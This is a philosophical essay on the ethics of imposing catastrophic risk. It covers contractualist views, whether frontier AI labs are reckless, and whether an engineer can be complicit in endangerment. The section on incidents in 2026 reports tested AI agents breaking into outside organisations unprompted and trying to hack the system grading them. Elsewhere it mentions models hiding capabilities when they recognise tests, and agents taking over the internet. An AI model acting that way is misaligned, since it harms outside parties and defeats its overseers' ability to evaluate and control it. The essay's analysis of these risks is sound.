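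An ex post contractualist treats the two cases differently. If the risks are independent, she knows that thousands of people will die, even though she can't name them. She must oppose the technology unless banning it would leave someone with a comparable burden. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) explains how that burden could be the death of someone the technology would have saved. Suppose speeding ambulances will kill one person, but two people will die if ambulances have to obey the traffic rules. The worst complaint on each side is a death, so the number of deaths can break the tie in favor of speeding. In the same way, a technology that killed 8,000 people might be permissible if it saved many more.

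Endörfer thinks the ex post contractualist should give a harm its full weight only if it is foreseeable, meaning that at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. As a rule of thumb, he says that a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1/*n*. A one-in-a-million risk to each of 8 billion people is far above that level, but the rule assumes that the risks are not closely correlated. If everyone lives or dies together, the chance that anyone dies is only one in a million. The deaths are then not foreseeable by his main definition, so the ex post contractualist may discount them.

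Steuwer describes a way to discount ex post complaints. We rank the people in each possible outcome from the worst off to the best off. We then discount the complaint of the worst-off person, whoever that turns out to be, by the chance that he or she comes to no harm, and do the same for the second worst off and so on. If the risks are independent, the worst-off person is practically certain to die, so his or her complaint is almost undiscounted. If the risk is correlated, everyone from the worst off to the best off has the same one-in-a-million chance of death, so the discounted ex post complaint is the same as the ex ante one.

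So ex post contractualists who discount find it easier to justify a small chance of killing everyone than the near-certainty of killing about 8,000 people. Steuwer shows how strange this can be with a case in which the government can stop a deadly comet in one of two ways. The first will make a man in Florida lose his leg, and the second will release a gas with a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. The expected number of deaths from the gas is one, and most people would presumably think a life matters more than a leg. But each Californian's complaint is trivial compared with the loss of a leg, so ex post contractualists who discount should release the gas.

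Ex post contractualists could avoid this by multiplying each Californian's complaint by the number of Californians. But they would also have to multiply each football fan's annoyance by the number of viewers, and might then have to leave Jones in the transmitter room. They could answer that even a tiny risk of death is a more serious kind of complaint than missing a match. Steuwer replies that ex ante contractualists could say the same, and that this would remove much of the reason for preferring the ex post view.

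The legal philosopher Victor Tadros might defend treating the two cases differently. He compares a policy that will certainly kill one person with a policy that has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Tadros prefers the second policy because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid a death that is certain to occur. Steuwer objects that this makes a second death matter less than the first, although it is just as bad for the person who dies. His objection seems right, and it is even harder to believe that the deaths of 8 billion people matter less because they would happen together.

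Many people would say that killing everyone is worse than the deaths alone, because it would also end human history. Contractualists can't count the end of human history as a complaint, since they consider only objections that individuals can make on their own behalf.

### The same risk at 10%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone and a 90% chance that it kills nobody. Each person's risk is more than half the risk in one round of Russian roulette. An ex ante contractualist thinks a 10% chance of death gives each person a serious complaint. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the probability of the harm agrees, because the worst-off person, like everyone else, has a 10% chance of dying.

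Ex ante and ex post contractualism agree about any perfectly correlated risk, whether it is one in a million or one in ten. A higher probability only makes the complaint more serious. If the risks were independent, the two views would still disagree at 10%, because about 800 million people would die and an ex post contractualist would give each of those deaths its full weight.

The ex ante and ex post views also differ if some people would survive the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill half the world's population at random. Each person has a 5% chance of dying, but there is a 10% chance that someone dies, so the discounted ex post complaint is twice as strong as the ex ante one. If the disaster would kill only one person in a thousand, the discounted ex post complaint is a thousand times as strong.

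Suikkanen's view makes a difference even when everyone would live or die together. On his view, people can complain afterwards that they lived under a 10% risk of death, even if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

What could answer such a complaint? The simplest answer would be a benefit that makes the gamble worth taking for each person. Consider someone who can expect to live another 40 years, and suppose that death is bad for her only because of the years she would lose. A 10% risk of immediate death is worth taking if the technology would give her more than 4.4 extra years, because

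0.9 × 44.4 ≈ 40.

A child with 72 years ahead of her would need more than 8 extra years. If the risk were one in a million, the 40-year-old in the example would need only about 21 extra minutes of life expectancy.

These figures are based on the assumption that people care only about their average prospects. Scharding (2020) objects to ex ante contractualism partly because people differ in how much risk they are willing to take, so some could reasonably reject a level of risk that others accept. A cautious person might refuse a 10% chance of death even for 20 extra years. Scharding proposes using a population's average attitude to risk, but people who are more cautious than average could still object that nobody had justified the gamble to them.

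Some people might not benefit at all. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and could be hit by falling debris. An ex ante contractualist can still permit air travel, because passengers would lose more from a ban than Jeb loses from a tiny risk. The same reasoning could justify a 10% risk of killing everyone. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, and a technology would give half of them another 20 years if it doesn't kill everyone. That half gains 14 years on average, and the other half loses 4. The people who gain would therefore have a stronger complaint against a ban than the others have against the gamble, so an ex ante contractualist seems to have to allow it.

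In an even more extreme case, only one patient will die without the technology. Banning it deprives him of a 90% chance of survival, while permitting it exposes everyone else to a 10% chance of death. If contractualists compare complaints one at a time, his is the strongest, so they should risk 8 billion lives to save him.

Frick found a similar problem for his own view. In his example, as Suikkanen describes it, rescuing a trapped miner called Gareth would use up money that could instead reduce a million other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. Gareth faces near-certain death and each of the others has only a small complaint, so an ex ante contractualist would rescue him, even though about 20,000 more of the other miners would be expected to die. Frick concludes that people's well-being must also matter in ways that contractualism leaves out. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and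 Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is sympathetic to ex ante contractualism but also accepts that it may not be a complete ethics of risk.

Steuwer allows another solution, in which contractualists add complaints together when each is serious enough to be relevant to the complaint on the other side. Missing a football match is not relevant to Jones's pain, but a 10% chance of death is plausibly relevant to the patient's death. Eight billion such complaints would then outweigh the patient's. Adding complaints together is less plausible for a one-in-a-million risk, because each complaint is so slight.

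Compensating victims afterwards would not help if the risk is that everyone dies. Endörfer thinks the ex post view is strongest on this kind of compensation. Suppose Jeb has a one-in-a-million chance of losing his arm to falling debris, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. Paying everyone at risk 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person who is hit. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer the larger payment, and could tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his 50 cents, which Endörfer reasonably calls callous. But he accepts that no payment can make up for death, and if everyone died there would be nobody left to pay or be paid. The benefits that justify the gamble would have to reach people before the catastrophe, or if it never happened.

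Even a benefit that outweighs the risk might not justify imposing it. Endörfer says people can reject some conduct because of the way it treats them, however much they benefit. His example is shooting at people's legs with a mostly loaded revolver and then compensating anyone who is hit. Whether developing AI without people's consent is wrong in this way is a question about the labs themselves.

### Can anyone act on an ex post test?

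Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, criticises legal and moral theories that treat imposing a risk and causing a harm as different kinds of conduct. She thinks they are the same conduct, seen before and after the outcome. For example, driving at 25 miles an hour is the same conduct whether or not a pedestrian steps into the road and is hit.

If Fried is right, people can't determine in advance what they may do by asking whether their conduct harms others. Almost anything someone does might harm somebody, so if "harm" includes the risk of harm, almost all conduct is harmful. If it includes only harm that has already happened, no conduct is harmful at the moment of choice. Either way, people need another test to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and Fried doubts that critics of cost-benefit analysis have found one.

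Her example is a new vaccine against AIDS. A regulator approves it because the expected benefits exceed the risks, and within a year it has saved thousands of people and killed one. Suppose a court then rules that the company should never have sold it, because it had a duty not to injure anyone. The company must now decide whether to keep selling a vaccine that will save thousands more people and probably kill a few. If the ruling means only that the company must compensate the victim's family, it can pay them and keep selling. But if the ruling means that the sale itself was wrong, the court has condemned the same act that the regulator approved.

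This is a strong objection to anyone who waits for the actual outcome before deciding whether an act was permissible. It is weaker against ex post contractualists such as Endörfer, who consider the outcome they expect. They don't need to wait for plane debris to hit Jeb, because they already know that air travel will eventually injure someone like him. When risks are independent and the population is large, the number of victims is so predictable that an ex post test can guide a decision as well as an ex ante one. But the ex post test might still forbid too much. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James argues that ex post complaints make most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante approach may be hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis.

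A correlated risk removes this predictability. At 10%, the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, but it would be absurd to ignore the chance that everyone does. An ex post contractualist also can't treat everyone's death as certain, because then even a one-in-a-million risk would count as certain death for everyone. She has to discount the deaths by their probability, which gives the same complaint as the ex ante view.

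She could refuse to discount and wait for the outcome. But someone deciding whether to develop the technology has to choose before it is known, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to learn that the choice had been wrong.

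## Are frontier AI labs wrongfully imposing a catastrophic risk?

The engineer can be complicit only if her company is wrongly exposing people to a risk of catastrophe. People disagree about how large that risk is and what could justify it.

### The taxi and the bridge

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins his case against the labs with a hypothetical taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

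Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He thinks three differences make the case against Altman stronger. The passenger knows the odds of a crash, while nobody has reliable odds for an AI model. An AI company can offer much more than five minutes, but it also risks eight billion lives instead of four. Finally, the driver asks before taking the risk, and Altman does not.

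The first two could also help Altman. Nobody knows the odds, and they might be far lower than 1%. Five minutes is also such a trivial gain that we can learn little from refusing the jump about what to do when the gain is large. If one of the passengers were dying and the hospital were across the canal, the family might well agree to jump, but they would still expect the driver to ask.

The labs' leaders have publicly acknowledged the danger. Häggström points out that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both men signed a public statement about extinction risk that year. Since the labs are aware of the danger, whether they are reckless under the Model Penal Code's definition depends mainly on whether the risk is substantial and unjustifiable.

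### How much risk would be acceptable?

Nobody can reasonably demand that the risk be zero, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war. Häggström therefore borrows a limit from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. Aaronson's own is 2%. He accepts that much because AI might save people from other dangers that threaten humanity.

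A 2% risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, but by the same arithmetic as before, someone with 40 years left to live would break even on that risk if AI added about ten months to her life. Häggström doesn't specify a limit on acceptable risk, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. He admits that others may dispute this estimate, and argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

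Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to one model at a time, because a company that thinks 2% is acceptable for GPT-5 would presumably think the same about GPT-6, and its rivals would think the same about their models. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

1 − 0.98^*n*.

If each release carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35. If five companies made seven releases each, every company could say that its own models carried a combined risk of only 13%, but a catastrophe would be more likely than not. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases to 2% would require limiting the risk of each release to about one in 1,700.

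Real releases are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that today's methods of controlling AI have a flaw that would make any advanced model catastrophic, and no risk otherwise. The first advanced model would show whether the flaw exists, so the total risk would stay at 2% however many models followed. Some releases also add little danger. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. But the risk may grow as models become more capable, and a constant 2% per model would then be too low for the later ones.

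The figure of 35 releases is not a forecast. But a company that plans a long series of risky releases can't justify them by citing the risk of a single one, because the total risk grows with each release.

### How large is the risk?

The labs' simplest defence is that nobody has shown the risk to be large. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They think nobody can prove or disprove such predictions and would prefer researchers to study how people build and use AI now.

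This is a fair criticism of the literature, but weak arguments for a risk don't show that the risk is small. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so their review doesn't reflect anything AI systems have done since. On Oberdiek's account, a lab that hasn't investigated the risk can't treat the lack of proof as permission to go ahead.

Labs do investigate these risks. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". The report did not cover people deliberately using the model to cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, again rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. These ratings are hard to compare with a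 limit such as Aaronson's, because "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

Some Anthropic employees sound much more worried. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks says senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. Both were responding to Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

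The company's ratings and Hubinger's estimate can both be right, because the ratings describe existing models and Hubinger is thinking mostly of models that don't exist yet. But labs use what they learn from one model to build the next. A critic can therefore accept that every model so far has been very low risk and still object to the programme they all belong to. Even if the engineer's training run is harmless in itself, it might bring her company closer to a system that nobody knows how to control.

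Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the employees are wrong about extinction. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because these models' abilities are too uneven. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision.) He still calls the companies reckless, because he thinks powerful agents could do great damage without being superintelligent.

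Estimates range from Newport's doubt that this technology could cause extinction at all to Amodei's 25%, and there are no past cases to check them against. The gap matters a great deal morally because the strength of each person's complaint depends on the size of the risk.

A lab whose leaders believe the risk is 10% can't defend itself by citing the estimate of someone they think is mistaken. If Newport is right, such a lab would resemble Beth with her blank, except that it may have had worse evidence for its fears than she did. By going ahead, it would still have shown how little it minded the prospect of killing everyone. But if the evidence did not support its fears, it would not have imposed the evidence-based risk that its critics allege.

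### The incidents of 2026

No AI catastrophe has occurred, but in 2026 agents that companies were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses the most serious case, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone, and the targets had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the system grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. According to Amodei, similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

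These break-ins were small harms, and the organisations affected can complain about them in the ordinary way. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction. Newport thinks the agents were unusual. They had hacking tools and few or no safety checks, and they ran for long periods without supervision. He contrasts them with the coding agents that millions of software developers use every day. OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of records of those agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

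The break-ins are better evidence about whether labs can test dangerous systems safely. A year earlier, Häggström had given three reasons to distrust the tests that labs run before releasing a model. No finite set of tests can cover every situation the model will meet. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. And a company has to run a model to test it, so some of the danger arises before the results are known. The incidents of 2026 bore out this last worry on a small scale. They also show that a lab can expose outsiders to risk without releasing anything.

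Amodei draws a more alarming conclusion. He thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have been catastrophic, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His prediction assumes that agents become more capable without becoming better behaved, and that safeguards do not keep up. The damage he describes would still fall far short of human extinction.

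On Smith's account of risk, the incidents also weaken the defence that a lab has several layers of safeguards. An agent's escape from a test would once have needed a lot of explanation. It needs less now that there have been incidents at more than one company, although several more things would still have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe.

### Can the benefits justify the risk?

The stranger had nothing to gain from the revolver game, but most people might gain a great deal from AI. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping people find treatments.

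Benefits on this scale could make building AI now better than never having it, even at a 10% risk, since curing most major diseases might well add the few extra years of life needed to offset that risk. But the better comparison is with building it more slowly. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

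Suppose that waiting two years would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. For someone with 40 years left, this is worth about two years of life. A healthy person would lose much less than that by waiting two years for new cures, since she would probably live to receive them anyway. A patient who is already dying might not survive the wait, but it seems wrong to risk eight billion lives to save him, as the earlier case of the single patient suggested. The promise of great benefits therefore helps to justify building AI, but not building it as fast as companies do.

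Who benefits also matters. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers (2026), warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction to create a future full of blissful AIs. The commentary shows that some influential people have utilitarian sympathies, but not that any company makes decisions on this basis. A company that did could not justify the risk to the people it endangered, because they would be unlikely to accept a risk to their own lives so that other beings could enjoy the universe after they were gone.

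### Has anyone agreed to it?

A lab can't ask eight billion people for consent the way the taxi driver can ask his three passengers. In medicine, informed consent includes the right to refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that if everyone had this right over large projects, a single person could stop any project that affects the public, but that without it, calling what people give "informed consent" is misleading.

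Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would have prevented much of the technological progress that has made people richer. For example, an Amish farmer living under a flight path could have grounded every airliner by refusing consent. So a lab does not act wrongly merely because some of the people it puts at risk have not agreed.

Häggström proposes democratic consent instead. Voters would need to understand the risk, and it would need to be a central election issue. He says none of this has happened, and that polls suggest a majority in the West would like to slow the race towards superintelligence. The leading labs he writes about are American, but he doesn't discuss the fact that a vote in the United States would not give them the consent of people in Kenya or India, who would die in the same catastrophe.

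Someone could answer that elected governments could stop the labs and have chosen not to. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China.

But a government may allow something without having decided that its risks are acceptable. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If lawmakers are that slow, the absence of a ban is weak evidence that they approve. Lawmakers are also still deciding, since Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*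 (2026).

Legal permission is an especially weak defence for Anthropic, whose chief executive has asked for stricter laws. A company that thinks the rules are inadequate can't cite its compliance as proof that it is doing enough.

### Would others build it anyway?

Some people in the industry defend their work by saying that someone else would do it if they stopped. Häggström accepts that this helps explain what labs do, but denies that it excuses them. The shooter would not be innocent just because another man was waiting to take his turn. Häggström compares the industry's reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what seems best for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

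Amodei (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a careful company lowers the risk for everyone. He argues that the risk depends on how companies train, test and guard their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says he founded Anthropic believing that the overall risk could be lower with the company than without it. Other companies could copy its safety methods, and would have to match its practices to compete for staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually take much more interest in the practice.

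If Anthropic lowers the total risk, this is a serious defence. Imagine a gang is about to fire a revolver with two bullets in its six chambers at the sleeping stranger, and nobody can stop them. A bystander persuades them to let him take out one bullet, on condition that he pulls the trigger himself. The stranger's chance of death falls from one in three to one in six. Many people would say the bystander was justified, even if the gun went off.

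A new lab, however, adds to its rivals' work instead of replacing it. It is like a bystander who brings a second gun and hopes his example will persuade the gang to unload a few chambers of the first. Suppose careless labs would create a 12% risk by themselves, and a careful lab's influence reduces this to 9%. If the careful lab's own work adds an independent 4% risk, the total is about 12.6%, so its entry has increased the risk despite its good example. If its own work adds only 1%, the total is about 9.9%, and its entry has made everyone safer.

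Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The industry's history gives some reason to worry. Häggström says DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group started a company for idealistic reasons, which added more companies to the race.

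There is also some evidence of good influence. When Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says the labs have not given evaluators all the access promised. He also thinks the standards Anthropic encourages others to match are badly inadequate.

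Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Recent pauses show that a company can at least slow down for a while. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

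Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company kept releasing products. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's stock market filing mentions a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But even a real six-week delay does not show that a lab could stop for years without losing the lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

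Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. If Amodei would, his defence depends on what rivals would do, and he has reason to work for an agreement that would make the defence unnecessary. If he would not, he thinks the benefits justify the risk whatever rivals do, and he needs a better argument that AI can be built safely. Amodei says he believes it can be, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how the company would discover in time that it was wrong.

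The defence also can't cover every lab at once, since a careful lab can lower the risk only if others are creating more risk than they should. Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless" and says the industry must slow down. If he is right, at least some labs are already imposing a risk they can't justify. Whether Anthropic is among them depends on how fast and how carefully its rivals would work if it did not exist.

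## Can a person be complicit in a wrong that consists only of risk?

Suppose the engineer's company is exposing people to a risk of catastrophe that it can't justify. Nobody has died, so the engineer can be complicit today only if a person can be an accomplice to endangering others.

The case of the friend who lent the revolver raises the same question in a simpler form. Whether he is an accomplice depends on what a person can be complicit in, and philosophers disagree about that.

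### Contributing through the principal

Gardner holds that accomplices affect the world by affecting what principals do. *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2008) refines this by separating the results of a wrong from its consequences. A result is part of the wrong, while a consequence only follows from it. The victim's death is a result of murder, because there is no murder without a death, but the family's grief is a consequence.

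An accomplice's wrong also has a result, but it differs from the principal's. If one man helps another to kill, the result of the killer's wrong is the death, and the result of the helper's wrong is that the killer causes it.

When the wrong is endangerment, the result could be the danger itself, with the rest of the theory unchanged. By pulling the trigger, the shooter brought about a one-in-six chance of the stranger's death, much as a killer brings about a death, and the friend helped the shooter create that danger.

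This works only if a risk is something in the world that an act can bring about, so it suits objective risk but not the case of Beth, whose revolver held only a blank. She created no danger, so any wrong she did can't have had danger as its result. But Gardner thinks many wrongs have no separate result. When someone threatens or attacks another person, the wrong is the threat or attack itself, whatever follows. Beth's wrong could likewise consist of firing at a man when her evidence suggested that the gun might kill him.

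So the existence of a risk can be the result of endangerment, but Gardner's theory doesn't require this. In his earlier article, Gardner counts someone as an accomplice if her act has the consequence or result that the principal commits the wrong. A person who helps to deliver a threat meets this condition, even though threats have no separate result. The friend also meets it if the game was a wrong.

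The friend might try to justify himself by pointing to what would have happened without him. Suppose the shooter would otherwise have used a revolver with five chambers, so that borrowing the friend's gun cut the stranger's risk from one in five to one in six. Gardner thinks the friend could appeal to this reduction in risk only if it was his reason for lending the gun. He makes the same criticism of arms dealers who say that somebody else would have made the sale, because they are in business to make money and not to keep their competitors out.

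### Taking part without making a difference

In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) denies that accomplices must make a difference. Someone might give a burglar a spare set of tools that the burglar never needs. Gardner would say that the giver only tried to help, unless the spare tools gave the burglar confidence. Kutz thinks the giver can be an accomplice because the tools might have mattered.

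Kutz's main example is a group of American government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memos arguing that laws against torture and abuse did not protect many of the prisoners American officials were interrogating. He thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to approve them, and that some may have happened before the lawyers wrote anything. He still regards the lawyers as morally tainted by the torture.

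In earlier work, Kutz explained this kind of responsibility by what people intend. On his account, someone is complicit if she acts intending to do her part in something a group does together, even if her part changes nothing. Suppose five men volunteer to shoot an innocent prisoner, but one rifle holds a practice round by mistake. All five fire, and the prisoner dies. It seems wrong to excuse the man who fired the practice round because of the mistake, and Kutz's theory explains why he shares responsibility for the death.

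If risking harm is a wrong, however, there is another explanation. Like Beth, the fifth man did wrong himself, whatever the others did, because on the evidence he had, he was about to shoot someone. His presence may also have made it easier for the others to fire. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) defends the causal requirement more generally. When people hold someone to account for an event, they assume her actions and intentions help explain why it occurred, and it is hard to see the point of holding her to account otherwise.

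Under Kutz's theory, the friend's reasons matter. If he lent the revolver so the game could go ahead, he took part in a joint project of endangering a sleeping man, even if he hoped the man would survive. If he lent it only because refusing was awkward, it is less clear that he took part in that project. Gardner could still count him as an accomplice, since the shooter used the gun in both cases.

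The engineer, by contrast, clearly takes part in a joint project, though she may doubt that her work makes any difference. But the project is to build AI systems, and nobody at the company aims to endanger anyone. Busby reads Kutz as meaning participation in a wrongful act, not just belonging to an organisation that commits one.

An example that Busby borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman helps show whether the risk is part of what the company's employees do together or only a side effect. One bomber destroys a school to terrorise people, and another aims at a factory knowing that the bombs will also destroy the school next door. Only the first intends to hit the school, but the second still intends to drop the bombs. Similarly, if training and running a dangerous model is the act that imposes the risk, people who intentionally do it together are imposing the risk together, even if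 they all wish the model were safer. An employee whose work has nothing to do with dangerous models could say that she takes part only in the company and not in its wrong.

### Complicity by degrees

In *Grading Complicity in Rwandan Refugee Camps* and a later book, Goodin and Lepora treat complicity as a matter of degree. In their account, people are complicit if they knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, even if the contribution was only potential. For example, a backup assassin may be complicit even if the first assassin succeeds, because the killers might have needed him.

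Being complicit is not the same as deserving blame. Goodin and Lepora set out blame in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Responsibility" covers how freely a person acted and what she knew. "Badness" is how bad the principal's wrong is. "Contribution" depends on things like how essential her help was, how close it came to the wrong itself and whether anyone could have reversed it. "Shared purpose" is how far her aims overlapped with the principal's. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but he has no choice. His responsibility is therefore zero, which makes both parts of the formula zero.

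The friend acted freely, knew about the game and supplied the gun for it. He is therefore to blame, even if he did not share the shooter's purpose, as long as imposing a risk is wrong to some degree in itself. The stranger's survival affects only the badness of the game. If playing the game without killing the stranger is a third as bad as killing him, the first part of the friend's blame is a third of what it would have been if the stranger had died.

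The formula is only a rough guide, since nobody can measure these quantities. Badness also appears only in its first part, so applying the second part makes sense only when the shared purpose is wrongful.

Goodin and Lepora also think people can be complicit and still be right to act as they do. An aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord before it can feed starving people. They would say the agency contributes to the warlord's wrongs but may be justified because the alternative is worse. On this view, a safety researcher at a reckless lab could be complicit in its wrong without having a duty to leave.

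### From risk to complicity

Gardner, Kutz, and Goodin and Lepora disagree about how an accomplice must be connected to a wrong. None of them makes it part of complicity that the wrong must harm someone. That allows the following argument about the friend:

1. A person is complicit if she contributes to another's wrong and knows enough about it to share responsibility.
2. A wrong can be complete without harming anyone.
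3. Imposing an unjustified risk is a wrong of this kind.
4. The friend knowingly contributed to the shooter's imposing such a risk.
5. So the friend is complicit in a complete wrong.

The first step makes complicity derivative: the accomplice's responsibility depends on a wrong by the principal. Stewart (2014), in *Complicity*, describes someone who posts a crowbar to a friend in prison to help him escape. If the prisoner dies before it arrives, the sender is not complicit in anything. Stewart also considers a man who supplies a gun for a murder, but the intended victim attacks first and the recipient of the gun kills him in self-defence. The supplier hoped for a murder, but none took place. Similarly, if a lab's risk turned out to be justified by the standards of the previous section, an employee who thought it unjustified would have no wrong to be complicit in, even if she believed she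 was acting badly.

English law once took the idea that complicity is derivative further. Until 1848, Stewart says, an accessory to a crime could escape punishment if the authorities never caught and convicted the principal. Courts now require only that the principal committed the crime. There is no reason to be stricter in morality. If the engineer's company is doing wrong, she can be complicit before a court or a regulator says so.

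Anyone who accepts that secretly reading a friend's diary wrongs her, even if it does her no harm, should also accept that a person can be complicit in a wrong that harms nobody. Someone who lends the reader the key, knowing what he wants it for, is complicit in the wrong. Kutz points out that people can also be convicted of attempted crimes and of breaking regulations when they have harmed nobody.

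The third step is the disputed one. Anyone who rejects it, as the sceptic about pure risk does, should also reject the conclusion. Those who accept it on the basis of evidence-based risk must also consider that the principal and the accomplice may have different evidence. Suppose the friend secretly loads the revolver with a blank before lending it. The shooter still does wrong, because he thinks he may be about to kill someone, and the friend has supplied the gun. But the friend knows that nobody is in danger, and if the shooter would otherwise have found a real bullet, the friend may have saved the stranger's life. The friend contributes to a wrongful act but has an excellent justification. An employee with good private evidence that her company's system was safe might defend herself in a similar way.

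The friend is guilty of more than attempted complicity, even though nobody died. He would be guilty only of attempted complicity in either of two variations on the case. In one, the shooter leaves the friend's revolver in a drawer and plays the game with his own, so the friend tries to help but fails. In the other, the shooter falls ill and never plays, so there is no wrong for the friend to help with.

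Neither failure occurred in the original case. The shooter committed the wrong, and he used the friend's gun to do it. Nobody died, but endangerment does not require a death. The friend is therefore fully an accomplice to endangerment, though not to a killing.

### Two ways the law reaches helpers

Criminal law also distinguishes between helping with a completed crime of endangerment and helping with a crime that is never committed. The US Model Penal Code covers both.

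Under section 211.2 of the Code, people commit a crime if they recklessly do something that places, or may place, another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Section 2.06, which Kutz quotes, defines an accomplice as anyone who "aids or agrees or attempts to aid" in planning or committing an offence, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. If the shooter is guilty of reckless endangerment, the friend can be guilty of it as his accomplice. This matches the moral argument, since the shooter's crime is complete without a death and the friend's guilt depends on that crime. The friend could object that he knew about the game but did not have the purpose of promoting it. Whether knowledge or recklessness should be enough is a separate question.

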